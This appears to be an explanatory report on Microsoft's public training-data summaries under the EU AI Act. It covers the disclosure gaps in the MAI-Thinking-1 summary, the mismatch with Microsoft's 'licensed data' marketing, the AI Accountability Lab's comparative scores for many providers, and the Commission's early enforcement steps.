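The training-content summary is the only disclosure about a model that Microsoft must make public, so outsiders can judge it directly. It is separate from Microsoft's duties under the Transparency chapter. Microsoft's recent summaries explain fairly well how it used its data but give little detail about where the data came from. Researchers in Dublin give them middling scores, close to those for OpenAI's and Google's summaries. No publicly known EU action on training data names Microsoft.

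### The summary for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft published its training-data summary for MAI-Thinking-1 on 12 August 2026, the day the model reached the EU. Microsoft reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of the template's three size ranges. The public datasets include Wikipedia, code from GitHub, and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Microsoft also used data it acquired from other companies, its own web crawl, conversations with its Copilot chatbot, and text written by internal versions of the model.

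The passage on Copilot is the most informative. Microsoft used conversations from consumer users who had not opted out, after filtering out identifying information. In the later stages of training, the model wrote its own responses to users' messages, and a second model scored them. Microsoft states that it did not train the model to imitate Copilot's original replies. Copilot users can act on this disclosure because it tells them that their conversations may be used and that they can opt out.

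Microsoft collected its own web data between February 2024 and December 2025 with Bingbot, its search crawler. The company says it excluded paywalled pages, sites that had opted out of training, and sites on a US government list of piracy markets. Because Bingbot gathers pages for both search and training, a publisher that blocks it completely may also disappear from Bing's results. To stay in the search results but out of the training data, the publisher has to use the page-level tags that Microsoft says it respects.

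The summary is much weaker on which sites Microsoft crawled. In the field for the most relevant domain names, Microsoft lists kinds of website, such as blogging platforms, social networks, news outlets and online marketplaces. It also lists common country endings, including .jp, .cn and .es. It names no individual sites, so a newspaper cannot tell from the summary whether Microsoft used its articles.

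In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab also criticised most providers for not stating which version of Common Crawl they used. Microsoft doesn't state this for MAI-Thinking-1 either. Each version contains different pages, so without this detail researchers cannot look up what the model learned from.

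Microsoft answers two questions with general assurances. Asked whether it used personal data, for example, it writes that it "follows applicable laws and best practices pertaining to personal data". This question probably comes from California's AB 2013, which requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. Three weeks later, Microsoft left the question out of its summary for MAI-Image-2.6, which suggests that the EU template does not include it.

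Microsoft gives almost the same answer about illegal content. This is a more serious weakness under EU law because the template does ask providers to describe the measures they took. Elsewhere in the summary, Microsoft mentions safety filters and the excluded piracy sites, but it does not explain what illegal material it looked for or how.

The summary also contradicts itself about the types of data used. Microsoft ticks only text, but its description of the public datasets includes images for training models that handle both images and text. Microsoft may have copied this description from another model's summary.

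### "Clean and commercially licensed" data

Microsoft's marketing gave a different impression of the data. When it launched MAI-Thinking-1 on 2 June 2026, Microsoft said it had trained the model on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data" (quoted by software developer Simon Willison, 2026). According to ComplexDiscovery, a site for legal technology professionals, the message was aimed at lawyers and compliance staff at potential corporate customers.

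The technical paper Microsoft published at the same time describes the data as a mixture of publicly available and licensed material, and mentions Common Crawl and Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages. After Willison pointed this out, The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reported that Microsoft had claimed to use "only" licensed data. The launch statement Willison quotes does not contain the word "only", although many buyers would have understood it to mean that all the data was licensed.

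In Microsoft's favour, its crawler respects opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) points out that this is not the same as negotiating a licence with each publisher. But under EU copyright law, companies generally don't need a licence to mine text that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right.

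In the United States, Microsoft argues that training on books is fair use, an exception to copyright. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule on this. Microsoft told the court that an expert had found only 24 responses matching the books at issue among 8.2 million Copilot conversations. That evidence concerns what Copilot reproduces, not whether Microsoft licensed the data for its MAI models.

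The August summary confirms that the launch statement was misleading as a description of the whole dataset. Microsoft licensed some of the data, but it also lists Common Crawl and its own crawl as sources and acknowledges that the dataset contains material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. The summary is consistent with Microsoft's launch claim that it had not trained the model on the output of other companies' models, since Microsoft reports that all the synthetic text used directly in training came from its own models.

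### How the Dublin researchers grade summaries

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) offers the most systematic outside assessment. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the EU template into 242 checks, so that the provider's name and its contact details, for example, are checked separately. They scored each item as sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gave more weight to the important ones.

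The researchers combine the marks into two percentages:

- **Transparency** measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness** measures whether people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it, for instance to enforce their copyright.

One researcher scored each summary, and a second then reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but agreement between two people scoring independently would be stronger evidence of reliability.

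In January 2026, the team found only five documents to assess. The one for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 was the only one to fail, with 33% for transparency (a D) and 25% for usefulness (an F). The other four received at least a C+ on both measures.

Phi-4's document had no section on crawled data. Microsoft stated that it had used synthetic data but gave no details. When asked whether it had used public datasets, Microsoft did not answer, and instead replied that it follows the law on personal information.

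However, the researchers had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Microsoft did poorly partly because it had published something they could grade. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary.

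### The scores in December 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries, eight of them from Microsoft. The table shows all of Microsoft's scores and a selection of others from the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 97 | 97 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 90 | 97 |
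| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | 75 | 73 |
| Firefly | Adobe | 71 | 82 |
| **MAI-Image-2.5** | Microsoft | 71 | 46 |
| **MAI-Image-2.6** | Microsoft | 70 | 50 |
| **MAI-Code-1.1-Flash** | Microsoft | 70 | 50 |
| **MAI-Cyber-1-Flash** | Microsoft | 70 | 50 |
| **MAI-Image-2** | Microsoft | 70 | 46 |
| **MAI-Code-1-Flash** | Microsoft | 69 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66 | 47 |
| **Phi-4 Reasoning Vision 15B** | Microsoft | 63 | 39 |
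| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 | 53 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 | 49 |
| **Phi-4** | Microsoft | 32 | 24 |

Phi-4 still has the lowest scores on both transparency and usefulness. Microsoft's MAI models do much better and are slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on transparency. Adobe and Nvidia, among the best-scoring large companies, both score far higher than Microsoft on usefulness, so company size doesn't explain Microsoft's result.

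Small developers with open models have an advantage because many train on open data they can simply list. A company that uses only licensed data also has less to explain. AIAL leaves out questions that do not apply to a model, so a simple dataset can earn a high score with few answers. Microsoft has more sources to describe, and several of them are confidential.

AIAL is still assessing 12 of Microsoft's summaries, including the one for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft is missing one summary, for VITRA, while Google is missing 14, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, according to a list that AIAL describes as preliminary.

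### Do low grades mean that Microsoft broke the law?

Phi-4's F grade does not show a breach, because Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a compliant summary for the model. In *Phi-4* (2026), AI Accountability Lab's researchers were also unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as an EU summary. It was called "Data Summary" and did not mention the AI Act.

Microsoft may have written the Phi-4 document mainly to comply with California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after Microsoft last updated the document. The law applies to AI systems released since 2022, which would explain why there are also summaries for the earliest Phi models. It requires only a "high-level" summary of the datasets, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). A document could meet that requirement and still do badly against the EU template.

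That explanation does not work for the MAI models, which Microsoft released after the EU rules began to apply. Their summaries follow the template closely and state that Microsoft has signed the Code. For these models, the main uncertainty is whether AIAL's standard is stricter than the law.

The scoring is stricter than the template in some respects. Blankvoort and his colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more. MAI-Image-2.6 received only 23% for transparency on private data, probably because Microsoft refused to name its suppliers, citing confidentiality agreements. But as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the template requires companies to list unlicensed private datasets only if they are publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough.

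Usefulness is harder to judge. Recital 107, which explains the purpose of the summary, states that it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". This supports companies that give broad descriptions, but the same sentence, which Pinsent Masons quotes, also states that the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. AIAL is therefore measuring something the law is meant to achieve, although the Act sets no minimum score.

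Microsoft appears to fall short of the template itself most clearly by leaving out domain names. Large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, and small ones must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The limit of 1,000 makes little sense if a description of website types is enough. Microsoft could argue that the industry reads the rule differently, since almost every large developer has left out the names, but common practice is not a legal defence.

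The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly. It will not check whether a model was trained on a particular book or article, or settle copyright disputes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Copyright holders have to prove in national courts that the company used their work. A list of domains would give them a starting point, but Microsoft's summaries don't include one.

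### The Commission's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on training-content summaries and Model Documentation. It can request information, evaluate models, require a provider to correct problems, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and said before the August date that this would not change. If a company does not reply to a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer.

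Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He writes that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documentation ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream providers. A company that cannot get adequate information from Microsoft about a model could use the channel for downstream providers.

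Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously reported that many developers' training-data summaries lacked detail or were missing.

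Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was one. The first of her two criteria seems less likely to apply to Microsoft than to most large developers, because Microsoft has published summaries for nearly all the models on AIAL's list. VITRA could still have prompted a request. There is also no public record of whether Microsoft answered informal questions about copyright.

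AIAL, citing Euractiv, describes the AI Office as "investigating compliance" with the summary rules. Euractiv's August article reports requests for information, which are an earlier and milder step than a formal finding that a company may have broken the law. No provider, including Microsoft, is known to have been fined or ordered to correct a summary.

The companies the Commission has named publicly are OpenAI and Anthropic, and its concern with both is safety. In November 2026, it asked them for more details about recent incidents involving their models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.
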